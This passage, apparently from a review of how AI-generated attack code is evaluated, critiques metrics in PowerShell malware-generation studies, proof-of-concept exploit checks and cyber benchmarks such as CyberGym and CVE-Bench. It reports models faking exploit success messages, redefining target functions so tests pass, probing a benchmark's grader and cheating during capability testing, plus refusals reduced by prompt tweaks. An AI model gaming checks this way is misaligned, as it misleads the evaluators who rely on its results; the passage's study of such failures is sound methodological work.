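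CodeGen's ACCA score with unrelated context is lower than its exact-match rate, which should be impossible because ACCA passes every exact copy. The same happens with CodeGPT and CodeParrot. Improta and colleagues do not explain this, but they may have computed the two measures on different sets of outputs.

ACCA also added surprisingly little to exact match. In the 2023 study, it accepted about 20 more CodeT5+ snippets per 100 than exact match did. Here, without extra context, it accepted no more than exact match did. The vaguer intents may have led the model to choose wrong registers, leaving few correct alternatives to find. ACCA may also have rejected alternatives that a reviewer would accept. Improta and colleagues used ACCA in place of human review, citing its earlier correlation of 0.84, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

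## Running generated code and reference side by side

For PowerShell, evaluators run the generated script and the reference on identical machines, record what each one does, and compare the two records. This measures behavioural overlap (level 3). In principle, differences in the code's wording don't affect the result. For example, Liguori and colleagues list one sample output as a mistake because the model stored a command's result in a variable that the reference doesn't have. The command still runs, so the two records should be nearly the same.

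### Two runs from the same starting point

The code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state the evaluator can save as a *snapshot* and restore later. The comparison has five steps:

1. Restore the snapshot, which already contains the logging software.
2. Run the reference and save the log.
3. Restore the snapshot again, which undoes everything the reference did.
4. Run the generated code and save the log.
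5. Reduce each log to a set of events and compare the sets.

Without step 3, the first script could affect the second. For example, if the reference creates a folder, a generated script that creates the same folder would get an error because the folder already exists.

Both PowerShell studies that used this method logged events with Sysmon, a Windows monitoring service. *Sysmon v15.15* (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024) lists more than two dozen kinds of event, including a program starting, a file being created and a change to the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. By default, Sysmon does not log network connections or the loading of *libraries*, which are files of shared code that programs use. Two evaluators with different settings can therefore record different events from the same script.

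The evaluator also has to decide when two events count as the same. Every entry has a time and a process number, which change from run to run, so comparing complete entries would find no matches. Comparing only event types would treat creating date.txt and creating any other file as the same event. In an example from the 2024 study, each event consists of a program's name and the library it loaded, which avoids both problems.

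### Measuring the overlap

Suppose the intent is to test the connection to example.com, save the result in result.txt, and save the date in date.txt. The reference is `ping example.com > result.txt; Get-Date > date.txt`. The model writes only `ping example.com > results.txt`, which misspells the first file name and omits the date. A simplified log might contain these events:

| Event | Reference | Generated code |
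|---|---|---|
| PowerShell starts | Yes | Yes |
| ping.exe starts | Yes | Yes |
| ping.exe looks up example.com | Yes | Yes |
| PowerShell creates result.txt | Yes | No |
| PowerShell creates date.txt | Yes | No |
| PowerShell creates results.txt | No | Yes |

Let T be the set of five events from the reference and G the set of four events from the generated code. The sets share three events, so together they contain six different events.

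- Precision is the share of the generated code's events that the reference also produced: |G ∩ T| / |G| = 3/4 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the reference's events that the generated code reproduced: |G ∩ T| / |T| = 3/5 = 0.60.
- F1 combines the two: 2PR / (P + R) = 0.67.
- Jaccard overlap is the number of shared events divided by the number of different events in both sets: |G ∩ T| / |G ∪ T| = 3/6 = 0.50.
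- Exact-set match is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0.

Precision falls when the generated code does something extra, and recall falls when it leaves something out. For a single script, F1 and Jaccard overlap (J) contain the same information, because F1 = 2J / (1 + J), and F1 is never lower than J. Pianese and colleagues report both, calling F1 the Dice index. They say that the even higher Dice values corroborate the Jaccard values, but the Dice values are higher because of the formula, whatever the scripts do.

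### Raw events in the 2024 study

Liguori and colleagues ran every command several times and discarded events that did not recur, which removed much of the noise from Windows background activity. They also kept only events from the PowerShell process that ran the command and from the processes it started.

| Measure | CodeT5+ | CodeGPT | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 97.26% | 91.86% | 96.94% |
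| Recall | 80.94% | 85.23% | 80.97% |
| F1 | 88.35% | 88.42% | 88.24% |

The team concluded that the generated code closely replicates the reference's behaviour and can perform the malicious actions that the intents describe.

In their conference slides, Liguori and colleagues report a sample of only 35 entries, compared with 113 commands in the full test set. One command can change an average by almost three points, so CodeGPT's lead of about four points in recall could come from two commands. The F1 scores combine average precision with average recall, so they do not show how a typical command scored.

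### What an empty script would score

An empty script still starts PowerShell, which loads many libraries before it reads the script. Running the reference loads them too, so these events match no matter what the generated script does. The execution section of the 2024 study doesn't report a baseline score for an empty script.

The connection example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the log also contains 95 libraries that PowerShell loads whenever it starts.

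| Script compared with the reference | F1 without the library loads | F1 with the library loads |
|---|---|---|
| The model's line | 0.667 | 0.985 |
| An empty script | 0.333 | 0.980 |

The model's line did much better than the empty script before the libraries were counted. Afterwards the difference is half a percentage point.

Start-up events probably made up a large part of the logs in the 2024 study. In the published example, each of the two single-line commands produced well over a hundred events. All the events shown are library loads, including ntdll.dll, which Windows loads into every ordinary process. The team's filters would not have removed these events, because they come from the right process and recur in every run.

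The three models' results also look like what start-up events would produce. An empty script has a precision of 100%, since its start-up events all occur in the reference run too. If start-up accounted for 80% of the reference's events, the empty script would have a recall of 80% and an F1 of 89%, slightly higher than all three models. The true share is unknown and good commands could get the same scores, so this doesn't mean that the models' commands did nothing.

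If start-up events make up a share b of the reference's events and always match, the recall for the remaining events is:

(recall − b) / (1 − b)

The table applies this formula to a recall of 81%, roughly the figure for CodeT5+ and CodeGen. The formula is exact for one command but approximate for an average over many commands.

| Start-up share of the reference's events | Recall for the other events |
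|---|---|
| 20% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 70% | 37% |
| 80% | 5% |

The same published score could therefore come from commands that did most of what they should or from commands that did almost nothing. In one of the team's sample outputs, the model added "HTML" to the name of a command, so PowerShell would presumably report that no such command exists. The run would still share all its start-up events with the reference, which could raise its score.

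An evaluator can filter out background events by running an empty script on the same machine and removing the events it produces from both the generated and reference sets. The team already ran every command several times, so this would have added little work.

### Detection rules in the 2026 study

Pianese and colleagues replaced raw events with *detection rules*, the patterns defenders search for in logs to find suspicious activity. They note that their earlier study compared only the fairly small logs of one-line commands, and they argue that rules separate an attacker's actions from routine system activity more accurately. The rules come from the Sigma project's public collection; the project also maintains a common format for such patterns. For each script, the set now contains the rules it triggered instead of the events it caused.

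They used 198 rules, all with one of the two highest severity ratings in their table, high or critical.

| Source of the events | Rules |
|---|---|
| Sysmon: processes | 87 |
| Sysmon: files and registry | 43 |
| PowerShell's own log | 28 |
| Windows System and Security logs | 23 |
| Sysmon: network and name lookups | 17 |

They removed rules that running any script would trigger, such as "New PowerShell Instance Created". This appears to have solved the start-up problem, because 24 of the 236 references in the test set triggered no rule, and they would have if starting PowerShell still triggered one. An empty script should therefore trigger nothing and have a Jaccard overlap of 0 with any reference that triggered a rule.

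The team scored only the 212 samples whose references triggered at least one rule. For the other 24, if the generated code also triggered no rules, the overlap score would be undefined because it would divide zero by zero. But leaving them out also means that generated code for those samples could trigger several rules without lowering the score.

The table gives the exact-match rates at full numerical precision. DeepSeek-Coder also had a median Jaccard overlap of 84.5%.

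| Model | Same set of rules as the reference |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 46.6% |
| Yi-Coder | 41.3% |
| Unnamed model | 30.8% |

None of these rates corresponds to a whole number of scripts out of 212. For DeepSeek-Coder, 102 matches would be 48.1% and 103 would be 48.6%. The team may have averaged several runs, or the calculation may have omitted some scripts. If the omitted scripts failed to run, the published rates are too high.

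An empty script is also an easy baseline to beat in this study. Many attack scripts do similar things, such as downloading a file, so they may trigger the same rules. A generated script could then overlap with its reference without doing what the intent describes. Comparing each generated script with the reference for a different intent would show how much overlap to expect by chance. Pianese and colleagues do not report this comparison, though they already have the sets and would need no further runs.

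### Why the rule scores are coarse

When a script triggers only a few rules, its Jaccard overlap can take only a few values. If the reference triggers one rule, a script that triggers only that rule scores 1, a script that also triggers one other rule scores 0.5, and a script that misses the reference's rule scores 0. Missing one rule therefore lowers the score from 1 to 0, but if the reference triggered ten rules, it would lower the score only to 0.9.

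The published median of 84.5% suggests that the sets were small. The median of an even number of scores is the average of the two middle ones, and 84.5% is the average of 5/6 and 6/7. One of the two middle scripts may therefore have shared five of six rules with its reference, and the other six of seven.

The median also gives little information about the scripts that were not exact matches. For DeepSeek-Coder, 48.4% of the scripts scored 100%, so the median of 84.5% falls just below the exact matches. Nearly all the scripts that missed an exact match scored 84.5% or lower. If the exact-match rate had been two points higher, the median would have been 100%.

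Pianese and colleagues call the imperfect scripts "near-misses", partly because the median number of differing rules was one. This median has the same weakness. Half of the scripts differed by at most one rule, but most of those did not differ at all, and the other half could have differed by many more. The team's plots of the full distributions are better evidence, and they do show scores concentrated at the high end.

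One-line commands could account for many of the exact matches. They make up almost half of the test set, and a single command has fewer chances to trigger a wrong rule than a 200-line script. Pianese and colleagues don't report results for commands and scripts separately, so the 48.4% doesn't show how often a model reproduced the behaviour of a full malware script.

### Failed actions that look successful

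Many log entries show that a script tried to do something but not whether it succeeded. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* calls the events "observational, not interpretive". Neither study measured how often a failed action earned credit, but the logs' design suggests this could happen in several ways.

For example, Russinovich and Garnier explain that Sysmon records a name lookup whether it succeeds or fails. If ping.exe looks up example.com on a machine with no internet connection, the log still shows that the program started and made the lookup. The event they describe for the program's end gives only the time and the process's identifiers, so it does not show whether ping.exe received a reply.

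Some log entries contain more information than a comparison may use. Stevens (2021) tested the status code that Sysmon adds to name lookups in *sysmon's DNS QueryStatus Field*. The code is 0 when a lookup succeeds and returns an answer, and 9501 when the server reports no error but sends no answer. If the server reports an error, the code is the server's error code plus 9000, so a name that does not exist gives 9003. An evaluator who included this field could separate failed lookups from successful ones.

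Other failures leave no such code. Sysmon records when one process opens another, which is often the first step in reading its memory. A program that opens the process but fails to read its memory would produce the same event as one that succeeds.

### Rules that match the text of a script

Some detection rules examine a script's text instead of its behavior. Microsoft's *about logging* explains that PowerShell can record the content of every block of code it processes. Pianese and colleagues collected this log because it reveals commands that run only in memory, which Sysmon often misses. But the log includes the text even if the code has no effect.

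Stellar Cyber's *Rules Contributing to Suspicious PowerShell Script Alert Type* includes a rule for scripts that collect email. The rule searches the logged text for names such as `Microsoft.Office.Interop.Outlook`, a library for controlling the Outlook mail program. The harmless line `Get-Date # Microsoft.Office.Interop.Outlook` would meet that condition, although it only displays the date and mentions the library in a comment. A script written to collect email would also meet it, even if the script failed because Outlook was not installed.

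Rules for new processes can have the same problem, because Sysmon records the full command line. Roth's *Suspicious PowerShell Encoded Command Patterns* describes a rule that checks whether the program is PowerShell and whether its command line contains certain strings, including short forms of the option for encoded commands. The rule matches as soon as PowerShell starts with such a command line, whether or not the encoded command works.

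It is unclear how many of the 198 rules match text. The 28 rules for PowerShell's own log are the most likely to, since Pianese and colleagues list disguised code and the command `Invoke-Expression` as those rules' main targets. To the extent that rules match text, rule overlap is another similarity score, because a model that copies the reference's wording would trigger the same text rules even if its script fails.

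### Equivalent scripts that leave different traces

A correct script can also score badly because it gets the same result in a different way. For example, `whoami` displays the current user's name by starting a separate program, whoami.exe, while `$env:USERNAME` reads the name from a variable inside PowerShell without starting a program. If the reference uses `whoami` and a rule detects whoami.exe, a generated script that uses `$env:USERNAME` won't trigger that rule. This could happen often, because 87 of the 198 rules are based on process events.

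Name lookups can differ in a similar way. Stevens tested with ping instead of nslookup, a standard lookup tool, because nslookup contacts the server directly rather than through the Windows lookup service. Both tools find the address of example.com, but they would look different in a comparison based on Sysmon's lookup events.

The example in the 2024 study has the same kind of difference. Both commands download and run the same script, but one saves it to a file first and the other runs it from memory. Only the first should produce a file-creation event for the script. A defender might care about this difference in behaviour, but it doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know whether the downloaded script ran.

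Discarding events that do not recur can also remove correct actions. If a script saves its output in a file with a random name, the name differs in every run. A filter that compares full names would discard the file-creation event, even if creating the file was the script's only purpose. Detection rules can avoid this by matching the folder or file type instead of the exact name.

### What the logs leave out

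Sysmon can record direct reads from a disk, but it has no event for ordinary file reads such as `Get-Content log.txt`. Commands that only display information inside PowerShell may also leave few traces beyond start-up. If an intent calls for `Get-Service` and the model generates `Get-Process`, the answer is wrong, but the two commands could produce almost identical raw events.

The sets also ignore order. Microsoft recommends thinking about Sysmon data in terms of chains and timelines, but the overlap scores in these studies do not compare the sequence of events. For example, `Get-Date > date.txt; Get-Location > date.txt` leaves the current folder in the file, because the second command overwrites the first one's output. Reversing the commands leaves the date there instead, but the set of events is the same because both versions create or overwrite the same file.

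Restricting the log to PowerShell and the processes it starts removes unrelated activity, but it can also remove some of the script's effects. For example, a script can schedule a program to run later. The Windows scheduling service then starts the program, so the program is not a child of the PowerShell process. The 2024 study's filter would miss it even if the recording was still running when the program started.

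PowerShell 7 has separate logging settings from version 5.1 and writes to a separate log, according to TrustedSec's *Building a Detection Foundation*. An evaluator who collects only the older log would miss the text of code that runs in PowerShell 7. The 2024 study's example includes both versions.

### What the test machine contains

Reference code behaves as intended only if the machine has everything the code needs. Both teams therefore installed tools that many of the samples call, including the attack toolkit PowerSploit. In doing so, the 2024 team assumed that the attacker had already brought the tools onto the machine.

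If a tool is missing, a reference that calls it may produce only an error, and a generated command with a misspelt name could then match the reference's raw events perfectly. The 2026 study avoids some of these cases by leaving out references that trigger no rules. But a reference that triggers one rule and then fails stays in the test, and the generated script only has to match that failed run.

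Pianese and colleagues also simulated some of the conditions that malware depends on. They replayed recorded keystrokes so that keylogging scripts would have input to capture. A simulated network intercepted all outgoing traffic and supplied artificial programs to scripts that tried to download files. This setup lets a script continue when its original server no longer exists, and it keeps the malware off the internet.

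The simulated network also makes some mistakes harder to detect. If it answers every download request, a script with a wrong web address gets a file just as a correct script does. On a real network, the download would probably fail and the rest of the script might never run. The rule sets would reveal the mistake only if a rule depended on the address.

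## Testing whether the attack achieves its goal

A success check tests the outcome of a run, so it needs no reference code. In the date example, any script that writes the date to date.txt passes, regardless of how it does so.

The result depends on the exact rule. If the rule is "date.txt exists", a script that writes a folder name to the file passes, and so does an empty script if an earlier run left the file behind. If the rule is "date.txt contains 2026-10-07", a script that writes "7 October 2026" fails, even though the intent included no date format.

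Evaluators of attack code mainly use five kinds of check.

| Check | What a pass shows | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's verdict | An expert believes the attack worked | The expert overlooks a missing effect | The expert marks down an unusual method |
| A printed success message | The script reached the line that prints it | The script prints it whatever happens | The attack works, but the script stops before printing |
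| A secret string to retrieve | The agent obtained the string | The string was available without an attack | The answer is right but in the wrong format |
| A crash in the vulnerable version but not the patched one | The input triggers a fault that the patch removes | The patch also happens to block a different fault | The patch is incomplete, so both versions crash |
| A change in the target's state | The target changed as the rule describes | Ordinary use causes the same change | The attack has an effect that the rule doesn't cover |

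### RedShell's ten prompts

Bessa and colleagues had a person judge the results of RedShell's functional test. They set up a Linux machine, which they assumed the tester already controlled, and a Windows 10 machine with two deliberately vulnerable web servers. The tester knew about the flaws in advance. Ten prompts covered the stages of the attack, including downloading a scanning script, listing the running services, decoding a password and switching off antivirus protection.

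The team rated each resulting command in two ways. *Effectiveness* means that the command had the expected effect on the test machines. *Correctness*, unusually, means that the command follows accepted practice among security testers, as described in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An effective command can therefore still count as incorrect.

RedShell's version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored 100% for correctness, but ChatGPT did not. Bessa and colleagues describe both models as strong on effectiveness, so the perfect score reflects how the code carried out the attack rather than what it achieved. Among the differences they list in RedShell's favour, it downloaded a script into memory, while ChatGPT saved it to disk.

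Even a perfect score on ten prompts leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model's true success rate is p, its chance of ten successes in ten trials is p¹⁰. A 95% interval leaves out rates so low that they would produce this result less than 2.5% of the time, so its lower end is where

p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.69.

A model that succeeds on ten out of ten prompts could still have a true success rate of 69%. Nine out of ten would give an interval from 55% to almost 100%, so a lead of one prompt would not show that one model is better than another.

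Averaging three runs, as the team did, adds little certainty. Thirty successes in thirty independent trials would raise the lower limit to 88%, but these trials were not independent because each run used the same ten prompts. The calculation also treats the prompts as a random sample of testers' tasks, but the team wrote them for machines it had set up itself.

The prompts form one attack, but a person supplied each of them, so the test doesn't measure whether the model could plan the stages or connect them. An attack that runs unattended has to get through every stage it depends on. If ten stages each succeed 90% of the time independently, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time.

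A language model can also judge the code. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models this way on eight criteria. This is much faster than human review, but the judge only reads the code, without running it.

### Exploits that only appear to work

Researchers often ask a model for a *proof-of-concept exploit*, a program that shows an attacker could use a particular flaw. The simplest automatic check has the program print an agreed message when the demonstration succeeds. In *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such messages are.

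Researchers gave three models 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects and allowed up to ten attempts at each, with feedback after every failure. In the basic setting, an exploit passed if it ran without error and printed the required message. The researchers then reran the passing exploits with a tool that records which lines of code execute, and compared those lines with the known location of the vulnerability.

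| Model | Passed the message check (of 20) | Also reached the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 |

By the message alone, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, came first. By the second check it came last.

In another setting, the models also received a suggested route through the code, and an exploit had to reach the end of that route to pass. Fewer exploits passed, but a larger share of those that passed reached the flaw. GPT-5, for example, passed on 13 vulnerabilities and reached the flaw in 8 of them. Passing could still be misleading, because a language model had chosen the routes and 60% of them were invalid. Each model also had up to five routes per vulnerability and needed only one success, so the results from the two settings are not directly comparable.

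Across the 338 runs in both settings, 116 exploits passed the first check, and 65 of those ran the vulnerable code. The other 51 (44% of the 116) passed without running it.

Gezgin and colleagues report an even higher figure from manual review, which found 71.5% of the successful exploits invalid. That would be about 83 of the 116, and would mean that about 32 of them ran the vulnerable code without exploiting it. In their abstract, however, they apply the 71.5% to successful and failed exploits together, which is hard to reconcile with the counts because the two automatic checks had already rejected 81% of all runs. In a later version of the paper, they describe manual review of only the 51 exploits that passed the first check and failed the second. The 44% figure is more reliable because of these discrepancies in the manual review results.

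The invalid exploits went wrong in several ways. One checked for a test file but printed a success message whether or not the file existed. Another was supposed to show that plexus-archiver, a library for unpacking archives, could write files outside the intended folder. It never called the library's unpacking routine and instead attacked its own, which contained the same mistake. A third created the expected file by using a library normally, which any program is allowed to do.

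These exploits could fake success because they ran as ordinary programs on the test machine, with permission to print messages and create files. A new file is good evidence of success only if the exploit could not have created it without the flaw. An evaluator can ensure this by running the exploit from outside the target, or under an account that cannot write to the folder.

Other teams have had the same problem. *PoCGen* (2025), which covers JavaScript packages, describes fixed criteria for labelling false successes by hand. One criterion excludes certain exploits that modify a shared object directly, because the package is supposed to cause the change. *SmartPoC* (2025), which covers smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), warns that a model may redefine the target's key functions so that the test passes. The system cleans up the generated code before running it, and experts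 confirmed about 98% of the flaws it reported as exploitable. That percentage covers only accepted exploits, so it doesn't show how many sound ones the system rejected.

### A secret string

In *capture-the-flag* exercises, the organiser hides a string, called the flag, where only a successful attacker should be able to read it. Chen and colleagues' survey describes Cybench, a benchmark of 40 such challenges that gives one point for each correct flag.

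A script cannot pass this check by printing "success", because it has to output a long random string that it was not given and that is practically impossible to guess. The agent could still find the string without carrying out the attack, perhaps in a readable settings file or in a published solution that was part of the model's training data. Generating a new string for every run prevents the agent from reusing a published string, but not from reading the current one in a settings file.

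False failures often come from formatting, such as quotation marks around the string. The check also measures only whether an exploit can read a file, so one that could delete every file on the machine but read none of them would score zero.

### A crash that the patch prevents

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a short description of a flaw and the source code from before the fix, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The team builds each program with *sanitizers*, extra checks that stop the program with an error report when it misuses memory. Without them, a program may read past the end of its data and keep running normally.

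An input passes if it crashes the vulnerable version and leaves the patched version running. The second condition excludes inputs that trigger some flaw other than the one being tested. The agents often produced such inputs, with 759 crashing the patched version.

Some of those inputs should have passed. In 18 cases, Wang and colleagues found that the agent had triggered the right flaw, but the developers' patch had not fully removed it. The team corrected the benchmark by using the first fully repaired version in each case. Another 35 of the 759 inputs crashed even the latest version of the software and led to the discovery of nine previously unknown flaws. These inputs failed the task, although an attacker might value them more than inputs that passed.

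A test can pass falsely when a patch has a wider effect than intended. For example, a patch that makes a program reject very large files also hides every other fault that only a large file can trigger. An input that triggers one of those faults would crash the old version but not the new one. The team reduced this risk by excluding patches whose descriptions mention more than one repair.

A pass also shows less than the word "exploit" suggests, because the agent has crashed a program but has not taken control of it or read any data. Wang and colleagues list testing full exploitation as future work.

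The best score in their study was 22.0%, by GPT-5 with extended reasoning on a random subset of 300 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9% on the full set without extended reasoning. Both models date from 2025. Developers now regularly include the benchmark in their own reports on new models, including Claude, Kimi and GLM. Many of the same researchers also built a successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which uses 920 vulnerabilities to test whether an agent can find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it.

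### A change in the target

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, look for the effects of an attack. They set up 40 web applications with critical flaws from the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals:

- making the site unresponsive
- reading the server's files
- creating a file on the server
- reading a secret database table
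- changing the database
- logging in as the administrator
- raising an ordinary user's privileges
- making the server contact a forbidden address

A grading program on the server tests for each effect. To detect database changes, it calculates a *checksum*, a short code that changes when the contents of a table change. To detect administrator access, it looks up when the administrator last logged in.

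These tests detect a change but don't establish its cause. If any visitor can add a record to the monitored table, normal use alters the checksum. A site that breaks down under harmless traffic also looks as if it was attacked. The tests can miss real attacks too, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader misses any attack outside the eight goals.

An agent can also succeed by exploiting a different flaw from the intended one. In one task, the researchers described a flaw in a particular page of a payroll system, but the agent found an easier one in the login form and got in as the administrator. This counted as a success, though it shows only that the agent can break into the application, not that it can exploit the flaw described.

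*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found faults in the tasks or scoring of many agent benchmarks and proposed a checklist for avoiding them. For example, τ-bench counted empty responses as successful, so an agent that did nothing could score above zero. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), CVE-Bench's developers built these corrections into version 2.0. In version 2.1.0, they also tightened one goal to require the agent to run code on the server instead of just uploading a file.

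CVE-Bench tests agents in a *one-day* setting, where they receive a description of the flaw, and a *zero-day* setting, where they have to find it themselves. Zhu and colleagues give the best one-day score in the original results as 13% in one place and 25% in another. *CyberEvolver* lists that score as 12.5%, or five of the 40 tasks, and the best zero-day score as 10%.

By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had reached 90% in the zero-day setting without seeing the source code. That result comes from 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0, before the corrections, so lenient grading may account for part of it. Even if a third of the successes were false, the score would still be 60%, six times the best zero-day score from a year earlier.

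### Tests that reject good code

A test written around one expected solution can reject other correct ones. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 ordinary programming problems from real software projects. Evaluators score a model's repair by running tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

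That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. OpenAI selected the problems most likely to have faulty tests, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500. Still, a model that solved every problem correctly could score as low as 84%. A higher score might mean that the model had seen the expected solutions in training, which could let it pass even the faulty tests. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems.

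The same benchmark also lets wrong solutions pass because it has too few tests, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

Attack tests can also produce false fails because many models refuse to write exploits. In early trials with simple prompts, Chen and colleagues saw refusal rates of about 40% for OpenAI's o3 and over 82% for GPT-5. With GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was below 10% after small changes to the prompts. If an evaluator counts refusals as failures, a model can appear to improve just by refusing less often. In CyberGym, o4-mini scored poorly partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation. Evaluators should therefore report refusals and early stops separately.

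### Near misses

A pass-or-fail check gives a zero to both an exploit with one wrong number and an empty file. Jin, Fu and Li (2025) captured the difference in *Good News for Script Kiddies?* by counting the errors that kept each exploit from working. They used five exercises from SEED Labs, a collection of university course material on software security. They also made a refactored version of each by replacing variable and function names with meaningless ones such as `var1`, which doesn't change the program's behaviour.

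A second model reviewed each exploit and prompted for improvements for up to 15 rounds. None of the five models produced a working exploit for any refactored exercise, although some may have succeeded on two of the originals. GPT-4o came closest and typically made one or two errors per attempt. Jin and colleagues suggest that the models had either been trained on the exercises or relied on meaningful names to interpret the code.

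Many attempts failed because of small mistakes. In one exercise, every attempt miscalculated the length of a block of filler. In another, the attack works only some of the time and has to be repeated, but 60% of the attempts tried it only once. *PentestEval* found similar faults in exploits for web applications, where command-line exploits failed mainly because existing tools were misused.

An error count does not show how close an exploit is to working. A tester might correct a wrong length in a minute but need a day to find the right memory address. Jin and colleagues also counted errors by comparing the code with their own solutions, so they could have marked a valid alternative as a mistake. Their published procedure does not have the model run its exploit and see the result, which is how an agent would normally find a wrong length.

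The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and smaller models. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox and produced two working exploits, and that Claude Mythos Preview later found thousands of vulnerabilities in different kinds of software. The earlier models' one or two errors per attempt turned out to be a poor reason for reassurance, since later models needed to improve only slightly to succeed.

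### How cheating changes the score

An agent can sometimes pass a check without doing the task, for example by changing the grader or finding the stored answer. The evaluator then has to decide how to count the run. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 40 pass honestly, 20 pass by cheating and 40 fail. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating runs count as successes and 40% if they count as failures.

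| How the evaluator treats the 20 cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As successes | 60% |
| As failures | 40% |
| Leaves them out | 50% |

METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, had this difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The result depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider its figures robust.

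The boundary is especially hard to draw in attack tests, where the task is to break into something. CVE-Bench forbids attacks on the grader, yet some agents spent part of their time examining it. The success rate measures the ability to do the assigned task if evaluators count such runs as failures, and something closer to general resourcefulness if they count them as successes. The second figure may interest defenders too, but evaluators should not mix the two in a single percentage.

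### One success in several tries

Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so an exploit may fail on the first attempt and work on the fourth. Evaluators describe this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has made n attempts and c of them succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all failed.

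Suppose 2 of 10 attempts succeed. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78, compared with 0.20 for pass@1. The simpler formula 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 0.67, which would be right if the true success rate were known to be 20%. When the rate is estimated from a few attempts, this formula gives values that are too low on average.

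Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 2.5% to 56%, which corresponds to a pass@5 between 0.12 and 0.98.

Comparing pass@1 with pass@5 over a whole test set can show whether the successes are concentrated in a few tasks. *CyberEvolver* lists two best one-day scores for the original CVE-Bench, 7.0% and 12.5%, evidently for one attempt and five. If every task had a 7% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would solve about 30% of them. The much smaller rise suggests that the agents solved a few tasks fairly reliably and most of the others almost never.

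Trying different models or agents can help more. In CyberGym, four agent systems built on GPT-4.1 had similar scores, but their combined results covered 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best system solved alone. The combined figure is relevant to an attacker with access to several systems.

Pass@k is a suitable measure when the attacker can fail privately. Someone with a copy of the target software can run hundreds of attempts and use only the one that works. The main cost is then computing. Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic's work with Mozilla on Firefox cost about $4,000 over hundreds of runs and yielded two working exploits, or about $2,000 each. Counting only the successful runs would make the attack look far cheaper than it was.

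Failures hurt the attacker more when every attempt has to reach the real target, because a failure may lock an account, crash the service or alert the owner, and any of these can end the attack. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success and each failure has a 30% chance of raising an alarm that stops the attacker. The attacker then has a 43% chance of succeeding within five attempts, compared with 67% if failures had no consequences.

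Pass@1 is usually the relevant figure for a security tester who runs a generated command on a client's system, because the first failure may already do damage. Pass@5 is useful to that tester only if they can first try all five commands on a safe copy of the system.

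## From the test environment to a real target

Trying a command on a copy of the client's system first helps only if the copy resembles the original. Most test environments are easier to attack than a real target because the evaluators want to study the code, not the defences around it. Their results show what the code can do with certain obstacles removed, so readers need to know which ones.

### What the test machines give the attacker

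All three PowerShell studies begin after the break-in.

| Study | Starting position | Defences | Tools and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liguori and colleagues, 2024 | Commands run directly on the Windows machine | Firewall, Windows Defender and SmartScreen off | Attack tools already installed |
| Pianese and colleagues | Scripts run directly on the Windows machine | Security mechanisms off | Attack tools already installed, simulated network |
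| Bessa and colleagues | Full control of a Linux machine that can reach the Windows target | Switching off antivirus protection is one of the ten tasks | Two web servers with known flaws |

Of the three protections that Liguori and colleagues switched off, the firewall restricts network connections, Defender looks for malware in files and scripts, and SmartScreen warns about unfamiliar downloads. With all three running, some of the expert-written references would probably fail too, because antivirus programs recognise well-known attack tools such as PowerSploit.

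The 2024 team assumed that the attacker had disabled these protections and brought in the tools at an earlier stage, as in many advanced campaigns. They left for future work whether the code can evade detection. Pianese and colleagues assume that a user has opened a malicious file or that a software flaw has let the attacker in. They concede that their sandbox lacks the noise, delays and monitoring of a company network. They say they chose this deliberately, to compare generated and real malware under controlled conditions and not to show that either could get past a working defence.

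RedShell's starting position is realistic for an *assumed-breach* exercise, in which a hired tester begins with access to one machine and finds out how far an intruder could get from there. But Bessa and colleagues also planted the flaws themselves and wrote prompts that led to them. They describe the scenario as a mirror of real-world settings, which overstates its resemblance to an attack by someone who starts outside the network and knows nothing about it.

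A simple product shows which conclusions these set-ups permit:

P(attack succeeds) = P(code gets to run) × P(defences let it finish, if it runs) × P(it works, if nothing stops it)

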